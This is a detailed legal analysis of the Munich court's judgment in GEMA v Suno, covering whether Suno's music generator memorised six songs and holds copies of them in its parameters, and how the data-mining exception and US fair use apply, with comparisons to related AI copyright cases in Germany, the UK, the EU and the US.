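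**Songs outside the training data** would take less work to test because they need no second model. Suno said it had obtained the recordings of the six songs by mid-2024, but its other training data could be more recent, so unpublished songs would be safest. The tester would enter the lyrics, style and title exactly as GEMA did, and listeners would compare the outputs with the real songs. Frequent close matches would seriously weaken GEMA's case, because they would show that a generator can produce a song's tune from the words alone. The tests could also use software that detects plagiarised melodies, which *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* recommends for checking outputs.

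**New lyrics in the same metre** would test Suno's claim about syllables and stresses. If the tune of "Forever Young" disappeared when the words changed but the rhythm did not, rhythm alone could not explain GEMA's result. If the tune remained, rhythm alone might be producing it, or the model might have memorised the song and linked it to the rhythm of its words as well as their meaning. Repeating the test with a model trained without the song would distinguish between these possibilities.

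Roh and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on Suno. The outputs' average similarity to the original songs was 0.14 for random words, 0.42 for paraphrases with a different rhythm, and 0.91 for sound-alike lyrics. The sound of the words clearly mattered, but the experiment had only six outputs from random words and eight from paraphrases, and it had no model trained without the songs for comparison.

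**The model's own probabilities** would provide the most direct evidence. Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by comparing the model in question with a reference model that has general knowledge but has not memorised the item. In simplified form, the number of memorised bits is

M = log₂(p₁) − log₂(p₂),

where p₁ is the probability that the tested model gives to the item and p₂ the probability from the reference model. If the result is negative, it counts as zero. Suppose the reference model gives each correct note of a 20-note melody a probability of 25%, while Suno's model gives it 90%, both with the same lyrics and style. The melody then takes 40 bits to describe with the reference model and about 3 bits with Suno's, so Suno's model has memorised about 37 bits of it. If both models gave each note 25%, the result would be zero.

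Suno's transformer predicts audio tokens instead of written notes, so the test would need adapting. An expert could record the melody of "Forever Young" with a new singer and arrangement, then record a second version with a few notes changed to equally natural ones. If the model consistently gave the correct version a higher probability, and a reference model did not, the difference would suggest that the model had memorised the composition instead of the famous recording. For the diffusion model, the expert could compare how accurately it removes noise from the two versions. GEMA could not run these tests through Suno's website, but Suno could have run them itself.

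## Whether a song held in model parameters is a copy in law

The chamber found in paragraphs 242 to 261 of LG München I that Suno's models had memorised the six songs, and held separately in paragraphs 262 to 279 that this memorisation was reproduction, the legal term for making a copy. Suno could accept every factual finding about its models and still dispute the legal holding by arguing that a list of numbers is not a copy of a song.

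The classification matters because authors control the making of copies, whether or not anyone plays them. If the model is a copy of "Forever Young", Suno needs permission or a statutory exception just to keep it on a server in Germany, even if a filter stops every user from hearing the song. Otherwise, GEMA has to rely on Suno's copying of recordings for training and on the outputs the generator produces.

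### The two requirements

Section 16 of the German Copyright Act implements Article 2 of the EU's InfoSoc Directive, which gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", in whole or in part, however briefly. Neither text defines reproduction, but the Bundesgerichtshof defines it as any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly.

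Fixation means that the work exists in some physical carrier, such as ink on paper, the grooves of a record or the charged cells of a memory card. An unrecorded performance of a new song does not fix it. Perceptibility is direct if people can perceive the work without equipment, as with a printed picture. Indirect perceptibility, where they need a device, as with a record, is also enough.

The chamber acknowledged that the European Court of Justice uses this definition only implicitly. It found a clearer statement in a 2018 opinion by Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general (an independent adviser to that court). The opinion concerned *Pelham*, a dispute about a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk recording. Szpunar has since advised the court in its first case on generative AI.

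### From MP3 files to probabilities

The chamber began with the words "in any form", which mean that a copy does not have to be identical to the original. Courts have treated digital versions of printed books, compressed music files and image-search thumbnails as reproductions. A model that retained a song only in simplified form could therefore still contain a copy of it.

The comparison with MP3 files answers Suno's argument that tokenisation loses information, because an MP3 file is still a copy of the song even though nobody can reconstruct the exact CD recording from it. A CD uses about 1,411 kilobits for each second of music, while an MP3 file at a common setting uses 128, or 9% as much. The encoder saves space mainly by dropping detail that listeners would hardly notice, such as a quiet tone next to a loud one of similar pitch.

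Suno objected that the parameters break the music up. The chamber responded by comparing them to progressive JPEG files, a comparison it took from a 2023 article by Pesch and Böhme in a German law journal. A JPEG encoder divides a picture into small blocks and describes each block with a set of numbers, from its average brightness to its finest detail. An ordinary JPEG file stores the blocks one after another, but a progressive one stores the coarse numbers for all the blocks first and the finer ones in later passes, so the data for one corner of the picture are in several parts of the file. The chamber concluded that a work can be fixed in a model even if its traces are spread across many parameters, none of which would deserve protection alone.

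In paragraph 269, the chamber held that it does not matter if the parameters hold only probabilities, as long as the statistical information from training enables the model to generate likely sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the songs. The chamber reasoned that the directive is meant to cover new ways of exploiting works, so the storage technology should make no difference.

Perceptibility was easier to establish, because GEMA's staff had made the songs audible with the generator, an ordinary computer and a simple prompt. The need for a device does not weaken GEMA's case, since an MP3 file is also silent until software plays it.

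### Where the comparisons stop working

The two file formats resemble Suno's model in some respects but not in others.

| | MP3 file | Progressive JPEG file | Suno's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses detail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spreads related data around | Hardly | Yes | Presumably, across many parameters |
| Contents | One recording | One picture | General musical knowledge and, on the chamber's findings, at least six songs |
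| What the user supplies | A command to play | A command to open | In GEMA's tests, lyrics, style and title |
| Two attempts with the same input | Same result | Same result | Often different results |

The comparisons work for the first two rows, because they show that something can be a copy even if detail is lost or its data is scattered. They do not address the differences in the other three rows, and the chamber says little about how those might matter.

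The sharing of parameters between songs is probably the least troublesome difference. Some archive programs compress a group of files together and store material they have in common only once. If two songs on an album use the same drum loop, part of the archive serves both, and deleting one song means rebuilding the archive, but the archive still contains both songs. Similarly, shared parameters make a song harder to remove from a model but do not mean that the song is absent.

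Varying results are a better argument for Suno. Unreliable playback alone does not rule out a copy. A music player that holds an MP3 file of "Daddy Cool" contains a copy all the time, even if it plays the song only when an electronic die lands on six and otherwise plays something else. However, an engineer could find the file in that player without rolling a six, whereas the evidence that Suno's model contains the song is that the song has appeared in an output. How often it appears is therefore relevant to whether the model contains the song at all.

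The measure of memorisation used by Morris and colleagues makes this more precise. If a share f of the outputs contains a certain melody, random selection supplies

−log₂(f)

bits of the information needed to arrive at that melody. Suppose the melody has 60 notes and that, after allowing for the lyrics and style, a generator without any memory of the song would have two equally likely choices for each note. The melody then takes 60 bits, and whatever chance does not supply must come from the parameters.

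| Share of outputs with the melody | Bits from chance | Bits from what the model retained |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 60 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 56.7 |
| 1 in 352 | 8.5 | 51.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 19.9 | 40.1 |
| 1 in 1.2 quintillion | 60 | 0 |

Even if only one of GEMA's 352 possible recordings of "Atemlos" had followed the original, most of a melody like this would have come from the model. That supports the chamber's view that a copy need not appear every time. The margin is much smaller for a short phrase. On the same assumptions, ten notes take 10 bits, and if one recording in eight contains them, chance accounts for 3 of those bits and the model for the other 7.

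The last row shows why the ability to generate a song cannot be enough to make a model a copy of it. A program that picks notes at random can produce "Forever Young" if it runs for long enough, but nobody would call that program a copy of every song ever written. The chamber avoids this result by requiring *likely* sequences of tokens, but it does not say how likely they have to be, or compared with what. A higher court that accepts this approach may still have to set a minimum likelihood.

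### Suno's objections

Suno filed a legal opinion arguing that a copy must be a finished and separate object. On this view, the protected expression must be precisely and objectively identifiable in the carrier without any context, and the weights contain only statistical findings about the training data (para. 271). Nobody can point to the part of Suno's model that holds "Big in Japan", as one can point to the song's file in an MP3 collection.

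The argument relied on *Levola Hengelo* (2018), a dispute between two Dutch producers about the taste of a spreadable cheese. The European Court of Justice held that a taste cannot be a work because it depends on who is eating and when, so people cannot identify it precisely and objectively. The chamber replied that this requirement determines what copyright can protect, not what counts as a copy. The European court had also named musical works as an example of something people can identify precisely.

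This is the better reading of the decision. "Big in Japan" is a precisely identifiable work whatever form a copy takes. But the chamber's reply shows only that the decision does not support Suno's requirement. It does not explain what makes a set of parameters a fixation of one particular song, and for that the chamber relies on the song's appearance in the outputs.

Suno also relied on *FAPL/Murphy* (2011), a case about English pubs that showed Premier League football using foreign decoder cards. Satellite decoders briefly hold small pieces of a broadcast in memory, then overwrite them. The European Court of Justice held that the pieces in memory at the same time can be a reproduction if together they contain some of the author's own creation. Suno concluded that a court may not infer what a device contains from what it plays.

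The chamber found no such rule in the decision, which concerns when to assess the pieces, not how to prove what is in a device (para. 274). It also pointed out that a model's parameters stay in place, whereas the decoder's fragments vanish. Both points are correct, though the decision does not help GEMA much either. Engineers can find and display the parts of a picture held in a decoder's memory, but the parties disagreed about whether Suno's parameters hold the melody in a comparable sense before anyone enters a prompt.

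Suno also objected that no device can play parameters. The chamber answered that nobody needs a "parameter player" (*Parameterspieler*), because the law requires the song to be perceptible, not the individual numbers. Similarly, people who play a record hear the music, not the shape of the groove. A record player, however, adds nothing specific to the tune, while the parameters in Suno's generator act as both record and player, since they hold general knowledge of how to make music as well as whatever they retain of a song. This makes it harder to tell which part of the result came from a stored copy, but that is a problem of proof, which the chamber had already addressed.

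The chamber added that a copy exists even if only someone with special knowledge and full access to the parameters could extract the song. It acknowledged that a leading German commentary takes the opposite view (para. 278). The example of encrypted music files supports the chamber's view, because they are copies even though most people cannot play them. The result did not depend on this point, since ordinary users had been able to hear the songs by entering the lyrics.

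Suno's last objection was about repetition. It argued that a copy must be a stable state of storage from which one can reproduce the work reliably, as often as one likes and regardless of context, and that a raised probability falls short of this. The chamber gave two answers:

- **No such requirement:** Article 2 does not mention repeated playback. The German Act does mention it, in section 16(2), but parliament added those words in 1965 to make clear that records, tapes and films count as copies, and not to narrow the term.
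- **Requirement met anyway:** With full access to the parameters, the chamber said, anyone could reach the stored song repeatedly and regardless of context.

The first answer is convincing, but the second goes beyond the evidence. Someone with full access could repeat an output exactly by entering the same prompt and fixing the random choices, but would still need the lyrics or some other input, which is a form of context, to make the model produce the song. The chamber's published reasons do not show that the songs are accessible without such context. An appeal court could reject the second answer without changing the result.

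### Why the location of the servers mattered

Copyright is territorial, so German law governs only copies made or kept in Germany. Suno trained its models in the United States, so GEMA's claim under German law against the copies inside them depended on the edge servers in Germany that store the model.

The chamber recorded this storage among the undisputed facts (para. 25). GEMA had argued that Suno knowingly accepted that the model would end up on servers in Germany, even if it did not choose the region itself. Storing the model there was a separate act of copying, wherever the training had taken place.

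On 7 April 2026, four weeks after the hearing, Suno told the court that it no longer kept any model weights on servers in Germany. The chamber disregarded this because Suno had permission to respond after the hearing only on other matters. It also said the statement would not have helped Suno. Under German law, someone who has infringed a right once is presumed likely to do it again, and can normally remove that presumption only by promising to stop and to pay a penalty for any breach. Suno had made no such promise (para. 312).

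If Suno has moved its models out of Germany, it has avoided making further copies there without removing the songs from the models. German rightholders would still have claims about the recordings that users in Germany receive. Models hosted abroad raise the same difficulty in the English case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only the downloadable version of the model enters the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad. Even if the claimant won its appeal, the developer could presumably continue to offer the web version.

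### The same chamber on song lyrics

The chamber had already developed its theory in GEMA's case against OpenAI. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025) held that memorising lyrics in a language model is reproduction, even if no one identifies a separate data record in the model. It also accepted that comparing the original lyrics with the answer to a simple prompt can prove the memorisation. According to Conventus Law's commentary on the Suno case, the court extended this reasoning "from text to music".

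According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word without internet access. Suno's outputs, by contrast, had different singers, simplified accompaniments and, in the case of "Rasputin", a different chorus melody. The chamber therefore had to make a larger inference, from an altered performance to a stored song. The words "in any form" allow for altered copies, but the more an output differs from the original, the less certain it is how much of the song the model contains.

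OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court (LG München I, 2025), and the appeal was still pending on 19 August 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). That court also hears appeals against the chamber's judgment on Suno. If it rejects the view that parameters can be copies of lyrics, it would probably overturn the corresponding part of the Suno judgment on appeal.

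### Whether the London court disagreed

On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, said that Stability AI had used its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected Getty's claim that the model was an "infringing copy". Commentators such as Osler, in *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, presented the two rulings as opposites.

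The claims were quite different, however. UK law forbids importing and dealing in infringing copies, and treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this rule covered Stable Diffusion because training the model in the UK would have involved unlawful copying. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not claim the model was itself a copy or stored copies of its pictures. GEMA's case centred on the presence of the songs in the model.

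| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty v Stability AI* | *GEMA v Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Song lyrics | Photographs | Musical compositions |
| Claimant said the model contained the works | Yes | No | Yes |
| Court's finding | It did | It did not | It did |
| Could an article infringe without containing a copy? | Not in issue | No | Not in issue |

The courts made different factual findings about different models and works. According to Adde (2026), the London court in *Getty Images v Stability AI* found on the evidence that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's pictures. A music model could still have retained six hit songs. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested a range of language models on 200 books. They found that memorisation varied enormously between models and between books, with whole books memorised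 in extreme cases, so there is no general answer to whether AI models contain their training data.

The London and Munich courts agreed on some of the law. The London judge held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that a model does not become one through exposure to copied pictures during training. The Munich chamber also required the work to be in the model, and accepted that learning patterns from a song is not copying.

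The Munich and London courts may still disagree about what it means to store a work. The law firm Mills & Reeve says of the English case that the model does not store its training images, even though it may generate nearly identical ones. The Munich chamber would probably treat a nearly identical picture from a simple prompt as evidence that the model stores the original. But Getty never argued that its pictures were in the weights, so the London court did not have to decide whether a memorised picture would count as a copy.

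In December 2025, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this part of the case, as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled yet, as the permission is the latest step listed in the law firm CMS's case tracker. A win for Getty would take English law further than the Munich judgments, because a model could then be an infringing copy even if it had memorised nothing.

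### What scholars say about parameters as copies

GEMA filed a paper that directly supports its position. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model which has memorised training data is a copy of that data in the sense used by copyright law. They write about US law, which defines a copy as a material object that fixes a work so that people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. The German definition is similar.

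They reject the idea that users create the problem by trying to extract works, because memorisation happens during training and outputs only reveal it. They also reject comparing a model to a video recorder, which can copy any programme equally well. A model is better at producing some outputs, including works it has memorised, than others.

The chamber cited Cooper and Grimmelmann on memorisation and on ruling out chance, but the chamber's own standard is looser than theirs. They count a training item as memorised only if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. If the training item is the composition, the melody of "Forever Young" would probably pass that test. The chorus of "Rasputin" probably would not, because the output has a different melody. If the training item is the recording Suno trained on, none of the six outputs clearly qualifies.

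Cooper has since written a more cautious article with Mark Lemley, a copyright professor who has represented defendants in US cases against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic. Lemley and Cooper (2026) observe in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that copyright law has never had to decide whether something that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it. They think US courts applying current law will most likely look at how the model functions and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, though they regard this outcome as unsatisfying policy.

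This approach deals with the random note generator, because nobody could extract "Forever Young" from it in a reasonable time. It would also make GEMA's missing outputs more important. Four prompts for "Mambo No. 5" look like straightforward extraction. For "Atemlos", the answer depends on whether the tune appeared in most of the recordings or only one of up to 352, which the published evidence does not show. The Munich chamber says ease of access is not a condition, so in its view the answer would be the same either way.

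Critics in Europe have mostly attacked the OpenAI judgment, but their objections also apply to the Suno judgment because the chamber reused that reasoning. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as reproduction, even without a physical copy in the model. The chamber answers that the parameters are physical data on a server. The disagreement is over whether those data *are* the song in another form or only a means of making it again. A musician who knows "Rasputin" by heart can perform it at any time, and copyright does not treat the musician's brain as a copy. But a model's owner can duplicate it, license it and send it to a server abroad, which makes it more like the carriers that copyright already covers.

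Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a two-part post on a copyright blog, makes a different criticism. It separates the places in an AI system where copies may exist, such as search indexes, logs and outputs, and argues that the evidence against OpenAI consisted of outputs and assumptions about what they reveal about the parameters. On this view, courts should deal with infringing outputs directly and need not call the model a copy. That approach would have given GEMA a remedy for the six recordings, but no way to object to a model that retains the songs and filters them out of its outputs.

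Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, is sceptical of the whole theory. In TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*, he says rightholders moved to arguing that models act like storage devices even though, technically, they are not. This is a fair description of how a model works, but it does not settle the legal point, because the statutory definition does not refer to storage devices and a work can be fixed in an object that also does other things. The critics' strongest objection is that the chamber accepts probabilities as a form of fixation without saying when a probability is too low.

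### *Like Company v Google*

Only the European Court of Justice can settle the meaning of reproduction in Article 2 for the whole EU. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, comes from a court in Budapest. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, says Google used its news articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The Budapest court asked four questions, two about training and two about the answers.

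The case went to the Grand Chamber, which hears especially important matters. According to Google's lawyers at Hengeler Mueller, the hearing took place on 10 March 2026. Guadamuz reported in IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* that Szpunar suggested looking at the whole chain of actions leading to an infringement, instead of treating training and outputs separately. Google's counsel objected that copyright consists of distinct rights. If the court adopted the suggestion, whether the model is itself a copy might matter less.

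In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the court not to answer the two training questions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his reasons were that there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of press publications. Like Company had sued under a special right for press publishers that covers only such uses.

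Szpunar (2026) discussed training anyway, in case the court wanted to answer the question. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, he concluded that using protected works to train language models involves reproducing those works, and he treated the trained model separately from training. His conclusion about training does not by itself confirm the Munich theory, since a developer can copy works onto its computers during training without the finished model retaining any of them. He also warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases.

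The court is not bound by the opinion, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice on the training questions, they will leave open whether parameters can be copies. The Munich Higher Regional Court could then refer that question to them in the OpenAI case, or in the Suno case if that case reaches it. The Bundesgerichtshof, as the court of last instance, would normally have to refer the question if its decision depended on an answer that was still unclear.

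## How memorisation affected the data-mining and fair-use defences

Copying a song without permission can still be lawful if an exception applies, and Suno relied on two. It invoked the text and data mining exception in EU and German law for the model on German servers, and fair use for the training in the United States. Fair use is an American doctrine under which a court weighs four factors and may excuse the copying. The chamber rejected the first defence mainly because the model had retained the songs, and the second because it had produced recognisable versions of them.

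### What the data-mining exception allows

Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, permits copying works for automated analysis that aims to extract information such as patterns and correlations. A company could rely on it to copy 10,000 pop songs and measure how often the chorus is louder than the verse. The company would need lawful access to the songs and would have to delete the copies once it no longer needed them for the analysis. It could not copy songs whose rightholders had reserved this use, but it would pay nothing for the others.

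The chamber explained that composers are not paid for data mining because it does not harm them (paras. 283–284). Copyright does not protect bare facts about a song, such as its loudness, and nobody enjoys the music in a copy that only a computer processes, so the composers lose nothing they could otherwise have sold.

In paragraph 240, LG München I divides the life of a model into three phases:

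| Phase | What happens | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparing the data | The developer collects works and converts them into a machine-readable format | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| 2. Training | Software analyses the data and adjusts the parameters | The analysis itself needs no permission, but the exception does not cover works that remain in the model |
| 3. Use | Users enter prompts and receive outputs | The chamber assessed the outputs separately |

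The phases come from an academic article and a 2024 judgment of the Hamburg Regional Court. The Munich chamber had already used them in the case against OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

Memorisation happens in the second phase. Article 4 covers only copies made for the purpose of data mining, and the chamber held that a song retained in the parameters serves no further analysis (paras. 294–295). A developer may extract and keep the tempo of "Daddy Cool" as information, but retaining its melody goes beyond analysis because the melody is part of the work.

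GEMA's German claim concerned finished models that Suno was offering to the public. Suno could object that a melody retained early on influences later training cycles and so might serve the analysis, but this applies only while training continues. The duty to delete copies after the analysis also fits the chamber's reading, because a developer cannot easily delete one song from a finished model.

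### Suno's wider reading

Suno mainly argued that it needed no exception because the parameters contain no songs. If they did, it argued, section 44b would cover copies made at any stage, during training or afterwards (para. 90). It cited the official explanation of an earlier German law, which it said showed that parliament wanted to allow every copy that accompanies data mining.

The chamber replied that the earlier law dealt only with scientific research, and questioned why a German parliamentary document should determine the meaning of an EU directive (para. 298). Yet it cited the same document itself to support the point that automated analysis needs no permission. It also relied on recital 17 of the directive, which expects only minimal harm to rightholders, although that expectation refers to the separate exception for scientific research. The wording of Article 4 supports the chamber's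 conclusion better than the parliamentary document or the recital does.

The chamber also refused to extend the data-mining exception by analogy. Even if lawmakers had overlooked memorisation, it said, memorising a song in a model differs too much from copying it temporarily for analysis (para. 299). A temporary copy for analysis does not affect the market for the song, whereas a model that contains the song can compete with it. Developers control the risk of memorisation, but under Suno's reading the composers would bear the loss without payment.

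### The Hamburg decision on LAION

On 10 December 2025, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's appeal in his case against LAION, a non-profit organisation that compiles datasets for training image generators. LAION had downloaded his photograph to check whether it matched its description. The photographer had also lost in the lower Hamburg court.

The Munich chamber cited the appeal decision and agreed that, in principle, the exception applies to AI training (para. 285). It added that the directive is meant to encourage new technologies, and that the German parliament expressly mentioned machine learning when it adopted section 44b.

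The two courts therefore agree about the first phase, since LAION's download was a step in preparing data. The Hamburg case involved no trained model that had retained the photograph, so the decision neither supports nor contradicts the Munich chamber's view of the second phase. Suno could cite the decision to show that AI developers benefit from the exception, but not that the exception covers what their models memorise.

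### If memorisation cannot be prevented

In paragraph 304, the chamber said that the data-mining exception does not cover training on protected works if the state of the art offers no way to prevent memorisation. It did not find that this condition is met. It had heard no expert on the question, and the result for the six songs did not depend on it.

The sentence has at least two possible meanings. On a narrow reading, a developer may not rely on the exception for works that its model will unavoidably memorise. On a broad reading, the exception would not cover training on protected works at all if any of them might be memorised. The broad reading would largely contradict the chamber's statement that the exception applies to AI training. It could also exclude copying like LAION's, since someone who compiles a dataset cannot know what a later model will memorise.

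The narrow reading also has a practical problem, because developers copy the data before they find out what the model has memorised, and they may never test for it. The lawfulness of a copy could then depend on the result of training months later. Developers can reduce the risk of memorisation by removing duplicates, but dozens of different recordings of a hit song are harder to filter out than repeated copies of one file.

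Suno argued that such a rule would restrict a lawful business model and infringe its freedom to conduct a business under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The chamber answered that neither EU nor German law recognises a business model in which a company takes other people's property for free (para. 305). The Charter also protects intellectual property, other companies can offer licensed models, and Suno could take a licence itself. These points justify requiring permission for the six songs. They are less persuasive for the millions of recordings that a model may have analysed without retaining, because lawmakers have allowed companies to mine such works without payment.

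### The argument from the AI Act

Suno also relied on Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The article requires them to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including reservations against data mining, and to publish a summary of their training content. Suno argued that these duties make sense only if companies may sell models in the EU without licences for everything they trained on. It concluded that a provider that publishes the summary has met all its copyright obligations (paras. 93 and 302).

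The first half of this argument has some force, because a duty to respect reservations implies that developers may use works without one. But the chamber had already accepted that the exception applies to training, so the point did not help Suno on memorised songs.

Publishing the summary required by Article 53 of the AI Act does not extinguish rightholders' rights, because the summary is meant to help them find out about uses of their works and enforce those rights. The Act's recitals also leave copyright enforcement unaffected. The chamber added that the EU's code of practice for AI providers expressly states that following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law (para. 303). In any case, Article 53 took effect after the copying in dispute.

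### Lawful access to the recordings

The chamber also rejected the exception for a second reason, unrelated to memorisation. Suno had obtained the songs by stream-ripping, or turning an online stream into a permanent file. YouTube tries to prevent this with a "rolling cipher". Each recording has a visible address for the page where people play it and a hidden address for the file, and YouTube generates the hidden address with an algorithm that changes frequently. According to the undisputed facts, Suno bypassed this barrier (para. 13).

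The data-mining exception requires lawful access to the work. The chamber held that Suno lacked it, because YouTube lets people listen to the songs but uses a cipher to stop them downloading the files (para. 310). The cipher was still an effective barrier in law even though Suno got past it. The chamber reasoned that a law against circumvention would be unnecessary if protection had to be perfect.

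Suno could attack this reasoning by arguing that it had lawful access to the song and bypassed only a barrier to copying, which is the act the exception permits. The chamber itself says that a work freely available on the internet is lawfully accessible (para. 309), and anyone can play "Forever Young" on YouTube. The chamber's answer must be that access to a stream is different from access to a file. That is plausible, since a licence to stream normally gives no right to keep a copy, but the chamber does not explain the difference at length.

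Unlawful access would defeat the exception even if the exception covered memorised songs. But Suno needed the exception only for copying under German copyright law, and it had made its training copies in the United States, outside that law. If the songs were not in the model, the German model would contain no copy for which Suno needed the exception. That part of the judgment therefore depends on memorisation and could not rest on the bypassing of the cipher alone.

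The chamber did not have to decide whether anyone had validly reserved the songs against data mining. GEMA had put a reservation in the legal notice on its website. It also pointed to YouTube's terms of use and robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which pages to avoid. Suno replied that GEMA's notice was in the wrong place and not machine-readable, and that YouTube had no power to make a reservation for the composers. The validity of a reservation would be decisive for a song that a developer obtained lawfully and its model did not retain.

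### Why a Munich court applied US law

Suno argued that a German court had no jurisdiction over copying that took place entirely in the United States. The chamber relied on section 131 of the German act on collecting societies, which lets a society sue where an infringement took place. If different courts have jurisdiction over several infringements by the same defendant, the society can bring all its claims before one of them. The lawmakers of the 1960s were thinking of an event organiser who travels from town to town without paying for the music.

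The chamber applied section 131 across borders because, under a general German principle, rules on local jurisdiction also determine international jurisdiction. It added that the case had enough connection with Germany, since GEMA is based there and most of the composers are German (para. 134). The weak point is that section 131 refers to several courts being competent under its own terms, and a German statute cannot make an American court competent. The chamber replied that the text does not require every infringement to have happened in Germany.

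The German chamber judged the training under US law because an EU regulation known as Rome II applies the law of the country for which a copyright claimant seeks protection, even if that country is outside the EU. It still used German rules to assess the evidence and GEMA's authority to sue. The chamber refused Suno's request for an expert on US law and did its own research, partly in the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich (para. 426).

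The court found that the copying before and during training infringed copyright under US law. Suno had downloaded the songs, converted them into other formats and made backups, and each step created copies. The claim did not cover whether the parameters themselves are copies under US law (para. 445). The finding under US law could therefore stand even if a higher court decided that a model is not a copy of the songs it has memorised, provided that fair use did not excuse the training.

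### The four factors

US courts weigh the fair-use factors together, so no single one decides the case. The parties disagreed about all four (paras. 43 and 80):

| Factor | GEMA's argument | Suno's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | The model generates copies of the originals and creates nothing fundamentally new | Training extracts information about style and structure, a highly transformative purpose |
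| Nature of the work | The songs are highly creative | The songs had already been published |
| Amount used | The complete songs, which reach the public through the outputs | No more than the purpose required |
| Effect on the market | The outputs compete directly with the songs | GEMA has not proved that people listen to the outputs instead |

In paragraph 428, LG München I finds that fair use does not cover the training copies because of the "substantially similar" outputs. The legal tests it sets out show how similar outputs can affect each fair-use factor.

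For the first fair-use factor, the purpose of the use, the chamber took its test from the US Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, which concerned a magazine's use of an Andy Warhol portrait based on a photograph. If the original and the new use have very similar purposes and the new use is commercial, this factor will probably count against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. Learning how disco works is a different purpose from entertaining people with "Daddy Cool", but a paid service that also performs the song comes much closer to the original's purpose.

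Fair use depends partly on the nature of the copied work. Pop songs are creative, which makes fair use harder to establish whether or not the model's outputs resemble them. But this factor can favour a copier who takes mainly facts or ideas. US courts have allowed developers to copy whole computer programs when they needed to learn how the programs worked in order to make compatible products. Suno said it wanted only musical information. An output with the melody of "Forever Young" is evidence that the model took in more than that.

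Fair use depends partly on how much of a work is copied. Suno used complete recordings, and it is undisputed that its training required them. US courts may accept complete copying if the purpose justifies it, especially when the copies stay inside a technical process that the public never sees. That would be a good argument for Suno if the songs had stayed inside its systems, but it is much weaker because users can hear them.

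Under the fourth fair-use factor, market effect, courts consider whether the new use could replace the original and what would happen if everyone behaved like the defendant. A generated cover of "Atemlos" could replace the original for some listeners. Because Suno's subscribers can make commercial use of the songs they generate, it could also replace a licensed cover, which may matter more to a composer.

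How often the generator produces such a cover affects the size of this harm. When the chamber considered whether the outputs reached a public, it said that a similar song on only every fourth or every 176th attempt would be enough, given 2.2 million visitors in one month (para. 394). The same reasoning can support some market harm, but the amount would differ greatly between the two rates. If users entered a song's lyrics 10,000 times, they would get 2,500 similar songs at the higher rate and about 57 at the lower. At the lower rate, few people would use Suno to hear "Atemlos", because the 352 recordings from 176 prompts would cost about seven dollars of a ten-dollar subscription, and the original is free on YouTube.

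Neither side offered much evidence on this factor. GEMA had filed one output per song and no figures on lost income. But fair use is a defence, and the US Supreme Court said in *Campbell v Acuff-Rose* (1994) that a defendant will have difficulty establishing it without favourable evidence about the market. Suno could much more easily have shown how often its users received outputs like those GEMA filed.

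### *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*

Suno relied on two June 2025 decisions by federal judges in California. In each case, authors had sued the developer of a language model for training it on their books, and the judge held that the training was fair use. Suno said both judges considered such training highly transformative.

In *Bartz*, which the chamber discussed in detail, Judge William Alsup stressed several times that no infringing text had reached users of Anthropic's model Claude, and the authors had not alleged otherwise. He wrote that they would have "a different case" if "the outputs seen by users had been infringing". The chamber took this to mean that he would also have viewed the training differently (para. 465). *Kadrey* can be distinguished on similar facts. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract the authors' books from Meta's model and got no more than about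 50 words from any of them.

The distinction is sound, since neither judge approved training a model that gives users recognisable versions of the works. But it does not show that either would have decided against Suno. Alsup's remark can also mean that the authors could bring a separate claim about the outputs while the training remained fair. He did not have to decide which meaning was right.

*Bartz* also separates memorisation from outputs more sharply than the Munich judgment does. Alsup assumed in the authors' favour that Anthropic's models had memorised books almost word for word, and still found the training fair. Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users. On this approach, fair use depends on what users receive, so an effective filter could help a developer in the United States, though it would not affect the Munich chamber's finding that the model is a copy.

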